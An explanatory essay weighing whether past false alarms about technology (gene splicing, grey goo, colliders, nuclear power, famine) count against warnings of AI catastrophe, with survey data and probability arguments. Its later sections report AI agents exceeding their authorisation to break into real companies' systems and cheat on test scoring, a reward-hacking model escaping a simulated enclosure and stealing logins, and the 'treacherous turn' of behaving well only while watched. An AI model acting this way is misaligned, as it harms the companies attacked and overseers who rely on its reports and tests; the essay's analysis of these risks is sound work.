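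Scientists then tested the fear and found that the usual laboratory bacteria survived poorly in the human gut. They also put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious to mice than the virus. Officials began to relax the rules in 1978 and exempted most experiments within a few years. Laboratories have since done this work on an enormous scale without the epidemics people feared, and bacteria with a human gene now make insulin.

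The preparedness paradox explains little here, because the precautions mostly ended and the harm still didn't come. The warning about ordinary gene splicing was a false alarm, but it wasn't alarmist, because Berg's group claimed only that nobody knew the risk and asked for a short pause while people found out. We can infer much less from this experience about experiments that deliberately make a dangerous virus more contagious, which biologists still argue about.

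### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become about 69 billion (2³⁶) in ten hours. In less than two days, the machines would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of material first. Drexler warned that tough machines of this kind might consume the living world, an outcome people called "grey goo".

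The arithmetic is correct, but bacteria can also double in under an hour, and lack of food, competition and overheating have kept them from covering the planet. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could not work at all, because the tools for moving single atoms would themselves be made of atoms and would be too bulky and sticky.

Drexler revised his warning in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix. They argued that manufacturers would not need machines that copy themselves in the wild. A desktop factory could make products from special chemicals and could no more escape than a printer could. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". But he and Phoenix did not call runaway machines impossible. They said that somebody would have to design them on purpose, and that the use of nanotechnology for weapons was the more pressing concern.

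Nobody has come close to building grey goo, self-replicating nanomachines that spread out of control, so the danger was not averted. As a warning about accidents in ordinary nanotechnology, it was a false alarm, and its author largely withdrew it. Whether anyone could build such machines deliberately is still disputed.

### Particle colliders

Before two large particle colliders opened, one near New York in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008, a few critics warned that the collisions might destroy the Earth. They feared that a collision could create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

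Physicists answered that similar collisions already happen naturally, because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth. The LHC's designers planned to smash protons together head-on at 14 TeV (teraelectronvolts, a unit of particle energy). When a cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into moving the debris forward, so it needs about 100,000 TeV to match such a collision. Rays that powerful are rare, but the Earth is large and old enough to have been hit by many. A 2008 safety review estimated that cosmic ray collisions with the Earth alone had already equalled about 100,000 LHC programmes.

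The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would travel at nearly the speed of light and might pass harmlessly through the Earth, whereas one created in a collider could move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Many of these stars have survived to a very old age.

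Toby Ord and two colleagues argued in 2010 that if an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the greater worry may be that the argument is wrong. If one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Independent arguments reduce this problem, and the physicists had several, including the theory that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once.

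The colliders have run for years without incident. Nobody weakened the beams or took any other precaution that could explain this, so the warning about them was an unusually clear false alarm.

### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power warned that a reactor could have a terrible accident, and they were right. In 1986 the reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. But many people also came to believe that nuclear power was more dangerous than the alternatives, which is false. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, compares deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year:

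| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The death rate for nuclear power includes Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident, but people dispute how many cancer deaths Chernobyl will cause. One high estimate is 16,000 across Europe. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so those deaths would raise the rate to about 0.2 per terawatt-hour, still less than a hundredth of coal's.

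Excess fear of nuclear power has led to deaths. Germany decided to close its reactors after Fukushima, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra pollution, mostly from coal, killed about 1,100 people a year. In Japan, about 2,300 people died from the stress and disruption of the evacuation, while the government has attributed one death to radiation.

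Countries also had reasons other than fear to build fewer reactors. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that American utilities ordered just 11 between 1975 and 1978, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. They also mention the unsolved problem of nuclear waste.

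Caution also explains some of nuclear power's safety record. About half the fuel at Three Mile Island melted, but a strong containment building kept in nearly all the radiation. Chernobyl had no such building. The accidents differed in kind, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that safety rules averted part of a real danger.

### The famines of the 1970s

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown faster.

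Ehrlich's defenders can point out that food shortages were a real danger in 1968, and that people averted them. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed high-yielding wheat, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. This would be a fair defence of a warning that famine would come unless farmers grew more, but Ehrlich had said that no programme could prevent the deaths. India had also begun importing the new seeds before his book came out, so he can't claim that his warning led to their use.

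The fear of overpopulation, which Ehrlich did much to spread, also caused harm. India's government sterilised more than six million men in one year in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure or by force.

### Lead and asbestos

General Motors and its partners began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because the lead made engines run more smoothly. The next year, five workers at a refinery in New Jersey went mad and died of lead poisoning. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that the wider harm would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

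A government committee studied about 250 men for a few months, saw no clear illness among drivers and garage workers, and found no good reason to ban leaded petrol. It asked for more research, which the industry then paid for and largely controlled for forty years. American regulators did not begin reducing lead in petrol until the 1970s. Between 1976 and 1980, the use of lead in petrol fell by about half, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. Researchers estimated in 2022 that more than half of the Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

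Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. It still causes roughly 5,000 deaths a year there because the cancers take decades to appear.

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of such histories. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) explains that the volume examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent the harm. Besides asbestos, the cases included benzene and mad cow disease, according to Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*. In every case, people had failed to act on warnings. The editors also invited industry to send examples of needless precaution, but received none that they considered suitable.

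### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, reviewed 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms or over-regulation. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry and campaign groups. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

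They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner list the verdict on every case, which gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
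| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Damage to the ozone layer is among the real risks. A book from 1994 had called it a false alarm.

The four false positives were a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people; limits on treating food with radiation; extra planting to guard against a maize disease that returned in a milder form; and the 1976 American campaign against swine flu.

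The swine flu case began when a soldier in New Jersey died of a virus related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the disease spread, an idea the committee never properly discussed. Officials stopped the campaign after about 40 million of 200 million Americans had been vaccinated, because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 people. Swine flu did not return that winter, but vaccination cannot explain its absence, since some 160 million Americans were unvaccinated. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

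Critics of precaution have good replies to the study. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that its criteria can label a risk "real" when nobody has shown any harm. Regulators often assume the worst to be safe, for instance about how much contaminated soil children swallow, and he says the study treats such assumptions as facts. Some of the study's verdicts are odd, such as counting the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk when American regulators class it as generally safe. The study also errs in the other direction by listing mad cow disease as undecided, although its human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

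The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Proving that something is harmless is so difficult that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". A scare that frightened millions doesn't count if no government acted on it. Only 32 of the 88 cases were clearly judged real or false, and 4 of those, or one in eight, were false. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false too would raise the share to 15 out of 43, a little over a third, which is too high because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

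These figures don't measure how often warnings in general prove false, because Hansen and colleagues studied only warnings that critics had called false alarms. Critics presumably chose their best examples, so it is telling that so many of their accusations failed. But the list omits scares that faded before anyone wrote about them, and all its cases concern health or the environment. To estimate a general rate, researchers would have to list warnings as people make them and then follow each one.

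The study does show that a warning's reputation as a false alarm is poor evidence that it was one. The table sorts this section's main cases and lists claims separately where a warning contained several.

| Kind | Warning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Embedded chips will fail in huge numbers in 2000 | Tests in late 1999 found a failure rate of about 0.001% |
| False alarm | Ordinary gene splicing will spread disease | Officials relaxed the rules and no epidemic followed |
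| False alarm | An accident with ordinary nanotechnology will release grey goo | Manufacturing does not need machines that copy themselves in the wild |
| False alarm | A particle collider will destroy the Earth | Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and old dense stars survive them |
| False alarm | Nuclear power is deadlier than the alternatives | Coal kills hundreds of times as many people for the same electricity |
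| False alarm | Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone does | Famines killed a few million |
| False alarm | Swine flu will sweep America in 1976–77 | It did not spread among the unvaccinated |
| Danger averted | Date faults will disable large computer systems | Engineers found the faults in tests |
| Danger averted | CFCs will destroy the ozone layer | Measured damage from chlorine, then recovery |
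| Danger averted in part | Reactors can have disastrous accidents | Chernobyl, compared with Three Mile Island |
| Danger ignored | Leaded petrol will slowly poison the public | Lead in people's blood fell when its use fell |
| Danger ignored | Asbestos dust harms those who breathe it | Thousands of deaths a year, decades later |
| Still disputed | Somebody could deliberately build grey goo | Nobody has built such a machine or proved it impossible |

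## Whether past scares count against AI risk

When Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, dismissed the warnings about AI as a movie everybody had seen before, he was reasoning from past cases to a new one. Stated exactly, the argument is:

1. Most past predictions of technological doom failed.
2. The warning about AI is a prediction of that kind.
3. So the warning about AI will probably fail too.

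Doctors reason this way when they tell a patient that a headache is probably not caused by a tumour, because few headaches are. The argument gives only a probability, which depends on what "that kind" means.

### Which past cases to count

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. A man of 90 who runs marathons is both a 90-year-old and a marathon runner, and the two classes give very different estimates of his chance of dying this year. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This advice is hard to follow for AI because the narrow classes contain very few cases.

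| Reference class | Settled cases | Danger was real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about computers, chemicals, genes, reactors and other technologies | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Forecasts of human extinction or the end of the world | Very many | 0 | 0% |
| Warnings by people working on the technology | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Warnings of the end of the world by people working on the technology | 2 | 0 | 0% |

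The first row uses the cases already sorted into false alarms, averted dangers and ignored dangers. It counts averted dangers as real and omits the one case still in dispute.

The third row includes two warnings not yet discussed. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that taking too little of it would breed resistant microbes, and it has. Bob Bemer, a programmer who had worked at IBM, warned in 1971 about storing years as two digits. Leo Szilard was right about the chain reaction, and James Franck's committee was right about the arms race. The three who were wrong are Edward Teller on the atmosphere catching fire, Paul Berg on gene splicing and Eric Drexler on grey goo. Teller and Drexler are also the two in the last row.

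The warning about AI belongs to all four classes, so a sceptic can cite the 0% rate and a worried person the 57% rate, and both will have their facts right. A 0% rate is also weaker evidence in a row with fewer cases. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next case will be the first success by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives 1 in 4 after 2 failures and 1 in 102 after 100.

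The second row has the most cases but mixes very different forecasting methods. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected the world to end on 22 October 1844 because of his reading of the Bible, so their mistake is a poor guide to a forecast based on how software behaves. The seven cases in the third row are not a fair sample, because people remember an inventor's warning that came true and forget the ones that came to nothing.

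People who work on AI also disagree with each other, which the third row cannot show. Yann LeCun thinks centralised control of AI is the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). On the other side, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who chaired the 2009 panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. He evidently finds the question worth his time, though he may not think an explosion is likely.

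### A worked example

The share of past warnings that were about real dangers gives a starting estimate for a new warning, and the features of the new case then raise or lower it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past warnings, 50 (5%) were about real dangers. Suppose 60% of the real warnings came with a stated mechanism, meaning a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen, but only 10% of the false ones did. That makes 30 real warnings with a mechanism and 95 false ones, so a new warning with a mechanism would have a 24% chance of being real (30 out of 125), up from 5%.

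All three inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Real warnings, as a share of all | Mechanism among real ones | Mechanism among false ones | Chance that a warning with a mechanism is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| 1% | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 5% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 5% | 60% | 60% | 5% |

History fits the last row best. All seven of the sorted false alarms had a proposed mechanism, such as escaped bacteria, a black hole or machines that copy themselves. Clever people can nearly always describe how something might go wrong, so having four steps does little to support the argument for existential risk unless those steps survive a test.

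Early signs of harm are a better guide. In all five real cases, something had visibly gone wrong before people dealt with the danger. Refinery workers had died of lead poisoning, for example. The same is true of about four of the seven false alarms (a soldier died of swine flu), but not of gene splicing, grey goo or particle colliders. So five of the nine warnings with early signs were real, compared with none of the three without them. Twelve cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and the test can fail badly at first, when a real danger may not have produced visible signs. Nobody saw the ozone layer thinning until 11 years after Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about it.

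Multiplying the effects of several features counts the same evidence twice if the features usually occur together. For instance, experts are more likely than other people to state a mechanism, so learning that a warning has both an expert and a mechanism behind it adds less evidence than multiplying the two effects would suggest.

The 24% is the chance that the danger is real, not the chance of extinction. If one in five real dangers ended in extinction (also an invented figure), the chance of extinction would be about 5%.

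### Why nobody remembers an extinction

Every forecast of human extinction has failed so far, but nobody would be alive to record one that had come true. Judging the risk of extinction from this record is therefore a form of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived to be observed.

If 1,000 planets each had a civilisation that invented dangerous technology, the technology might destroy 900 of those civilisations or only 100. In either case, historians on the surviving planets would find no such destruction in their own past, so they couldn't tell from that record alone which had happened.

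Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas has since argued that it does not bias risk estimates in the way they suggest. One reason to agree with him is that survival may be evidence. A civilisation is nine times as likely to survive in the second scenario as in the first, so a historian who is alive has some reason to favour the second. It is still disputed whether people can treat their own existence as evidence in this way, so a clean record is somewhere between weak evidence of safety and no evidence.

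Sceptics have a better reply that doesn't depend on that dispute. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of survivors to record it, so if technology had often come close to destroying everybody, history should include many disasters of that size caused by technology. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 1 to 5% of the world's people and the Black Death probably killed a larger share, but neither came from a technology.

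Suppose somebody in 1945 thought it equally likely that technology carried a 30% or a 1% chance per decade of causing a disaster on that scale. The probability of eight decades without one would be about 6% at the higher rate (0.7⁸) and 92% at the lower rate (0.99⁸). After eight such decades, that person should lower their probability that the higher rate is correct from 50% to about 6%. Survivorship bias doesn't undermine this conclusion, since people would have lived to record those disasters.

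The reply works well for wars and diseases, which vary in size. It works less well for AI, because a clean record from before a technology exists is almost no evidence about its safety. For example, there had been no airliner crashes by 1900 because airliners didn't exist yet. No machine before the 2020s could have taken control of anything important, so the lack of smaller takeovers in earlier decades is not reassuring.

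A gradual loss of control might not produce smaller disasters, because each step would probably look like a convenience. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, describes people delegating decisions to AI until "we are handing over more and more power to it".

Survivorship bias excuses only failed forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct one. Most people would have survived the famines that were predicted to kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s, so those failed predictions still count as errors.

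### AI and three earlier warnings

Both sides tend to pick the past case, and the feature of that case, that suits them. Asking the same five questions about each case makes this harder.

| | CFCs | Gene splicing | Particle colliders | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Chlorine destroys ozone, which laboratory work supported | Altered bacteria escape and spread disease | A tiny black hole or strangelet consumes the Earth | Four steps, some with evidence from tests and others argued from theory |
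| Who warned | Chemists outside the industry | Biologists doing the work | A few outside critics | Many builders and many outsiders, though other builders disagree |
| Early signs | Lost ozone, 11 years later | None | None | Agents that broke into real companies |
| Reversibility | Slow recovery over decades | Doubtful if a new disease spread | None | None if people lost control for good |
| What could refute it | Measurements of ozone and chlorine | Tests of the bacteria in animals | Old stars that have survived similar collisions | Separate evidence against each step |

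AI shows more early signs of harm than the two false alarms did, but the mechanism by which it would cause harm is less settled than it was for CFCs. As with the collider scare, the feared harm is irreversible, which makes a mistake more serious but doesn't make the harm more likely.

The warning about AI is weakest in the last row. Biologists could settle the argument about gene splicing with experiments on mice, and physicists could settle theirs by observing stars. Nobody has a comparable test for AI, but several findings would weaken particular steps. Step 1 would look doubtful if progress stopped for many years well short of human ability. Step 2 would be weaker if researchers could reliably read a system's goals from its inner workings and had evidence that the goals were the intended ones. Step 3 would be weaker if more capable systems accepted correction even when they had no way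 of knowing that they were in a test, and step 4 would be weaker if weaker systems could reliably keep stronger ones under control.

Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn" makes it harder to test whether an AI system is dangerous, because a dangerous system may behave well until it no longer has to. He may be right. But someone who treats bad behaviour in a test as proof of danger and good behaviour as a trick isn't testing anything, because no result could lower their estimate of the danger. If bad behaviour would have raised that estimate, good behaviour should lower it at least slightly.

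### What experts estimate

Without a decisive test, people turn to surveys of experts. The best known are by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the newest survey in September 2026 but conducted it in December 2024, so the answers predate the incidents of 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes how AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers. The group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading outlets for AI research in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. One question was about the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

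That doubling makes the change look bigger than it was. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median would probably have been 5% again if a few dozen of them had answered 5% instead of 10%. The average rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, to 18.3%.

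The AI Impacts question also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, so it is fairly close to existential risk in the wider sense. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the result more narrowly when he told TVW that the median researcher saw something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all".

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that the survey's wording, which asks researchers to estimate the chance of extinction, promotes the idea that AI poses that risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who has led all four surveys replies that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it, and concedes that an earlier description of it was terse.

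Wording clearly matters in other parts of the survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The two events should happen fairly close together, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an even larger gap in the previous survey. It also mentions a finding, from limited data, that forecasters tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The AI Impacts series doesn't show that pattern, because the expected wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

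The results also depend on who answers. Nine in ten of the invited researchers did not reply. In the 2023 survey, most of the groups that AI Impacts could compare had responded at similar rates, but it could not compare researchers by how worried they were. AI Impacts thinks people at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Self-selected groups can give far higher figures. The audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a median of about 50% before the speaker began.

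SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes another selected group, 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic whom the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed on video. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

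Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which thousands of researchers wrote about their worries in their own words. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

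Two small polls followed the incidents of summer 2026. The technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and other experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The institute offered prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, a gap that months of argument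 barely narrowed.

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 the institute scored some of the shorter-term questions, whose answers were by then known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who worried more about extinction did no better or worse than the rest.

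The scoring therefore supports step 1 of the argument over the view that progress would be slow, but it has no bearing on the other steps. It also can't settle the main disagreement. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity died out, and if humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 1% will score only slightly better than one who put it at 10%, because they gave survival a 99% and a 90% chance.

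| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, Dec. 2024 | Researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 10% |
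| Cybernews, Oct. 2026 | 103 researchers | Catastrophe from AI this century | More than 40% gave it at least a 10% chance |
| Svenska Dagbladet, Nov. 2026 | 50 Nordic experts | Extinction or similar loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%, and some declined to estimate |

The rows differ partly because the questions differed, so the table doesn't prove that experts became more worried. The differences within a row are more informative. In the newest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that "the field can't agree on anything", and that expert consensus deserves trust only where it exists.

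Nobody should quote the 10% estimate of AI risk as a finding about the world. Geoffrey Hinton acknowledged the uncertainty while defending the figure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he said, adding that 10% did not seem unreasonable. But disagreement over the estimate also counts against confidently dismissing the risk. If one engineer said a bridge had a 1% chance of falling and another said 25%, their disagreement would not be a reason to drive across it.

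A low estimate of AI risk is also a poor argument against regulation. One of Hanania's readers points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict the technology. If so, their estimates already assume regulation and would be higher without it. The Harvard survey avoided this problem because respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which is one more reason its figures are high.

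### What the incidents of 2026 add

For most of the previous two years, people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Then, in the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had gone beyond what their makers had authorised and broken into other companies' systems. Earlier evidence of this sort came mostly from staged tests, which critics could reasonably call contrived, but these break-ins affected real companies.

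The incidents are strong evidence for one part of the argument, that a capable system can pursue a task by means its makers did not want. They also show that a closed test environment can fail and that large numbers of agents can work together without being told to. A related experiment suggests how such behavior may develop. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Anthropic trained a model in a setting where it could exploit flaws in how it earned rewards, and that in later tests the model broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole login details.

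The evidence about resisting correction is thinner. According to SMARTmania, the outside investigators of the largest incident concluded that the agents' behaviour was mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scoring them so that they could cheat on it. The agents got hold of resources they were not supposed to have, as step 3 predicts, but for a narrow purpose, and people shut the operation down once they understood it.

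None of these incidents came close to causing human extinction, and sceptics who see AI as an ordinary technology with ordinary security failures could have predicted much of what happened. Events that both sides expected give little reason to favour either. The incidents should change the views of people who thought AI systems would never do such things, but hardly those of people who expected the systems to do them and be caught.

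The incidents don't show whether a much more capable system could do the same thing and keep people from stopping it. Many outcomes are possible between those incidents and a system that people can't stop. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from just before the largest incident, found that the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this, although in 2022 they had been far less worried about extinction. A person can expect serious accidents and also expect humanity to survive them. The Bloomberg article takes about that position. It says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the next best answer is probably not, though the odds are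 uncomfortably high.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Another objection is that even if AI might cause extinction, this shouldn't affect what people do. If a loss is large enough, any chance of it, however small, seems to outweigh every ordinary concern. Bostrom described this problem in a 2009 dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until its value, multiplied by the tiny probability Pascal assigns to receiving it, exceeds the value of the wallet.

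Something must be wrong with this reasoning, since anyone could use it to demand anything. Critics think campaigners on AI risk reason this way when they multiply a small chance by eight billion lives, or by everyone who might live in the future.

The usual reply is that the chances in question aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260. Aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody calls that standard a case of Pascal's mugging. At 0.38%, the expected loss among people alive today would be about 30 million lives, which is serious even without counting future generations.

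Some thinkers would ignore chances below a certain limit, which defeats the mugger's argument. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of one in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men did not worry about it. The superforecasters' figure is well above that limit, but spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it is about one in 20,000 a year, which is below the limit. A limit can't be the whole solution if whether a risk falls below it depends on the period chosen.

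The airline figure comes from tests of parts and records of flights, whereas the 0.38% figure for AI comes from asking people, so the AI figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But it could be wrong in either direction, so distrusting it is no reason to treat the risk as zero.

The objection is more useful as a warning about particular policies. A policy should be judged on how much it would change the chance of extinction, not on the chance itself, and the change may be tiny even when the risk is large. Suppose a pause in one country would lower the risk from 3% to 2.9%. That would save eight million lives in expectation. If the pause instead handed the lead to a more careless developer and raised the risk to 3.1%, eight million more people would die in expectation. The size of the stakes doesn't show which outcome is more likely, so judging the pause requires finding out how it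 would work.
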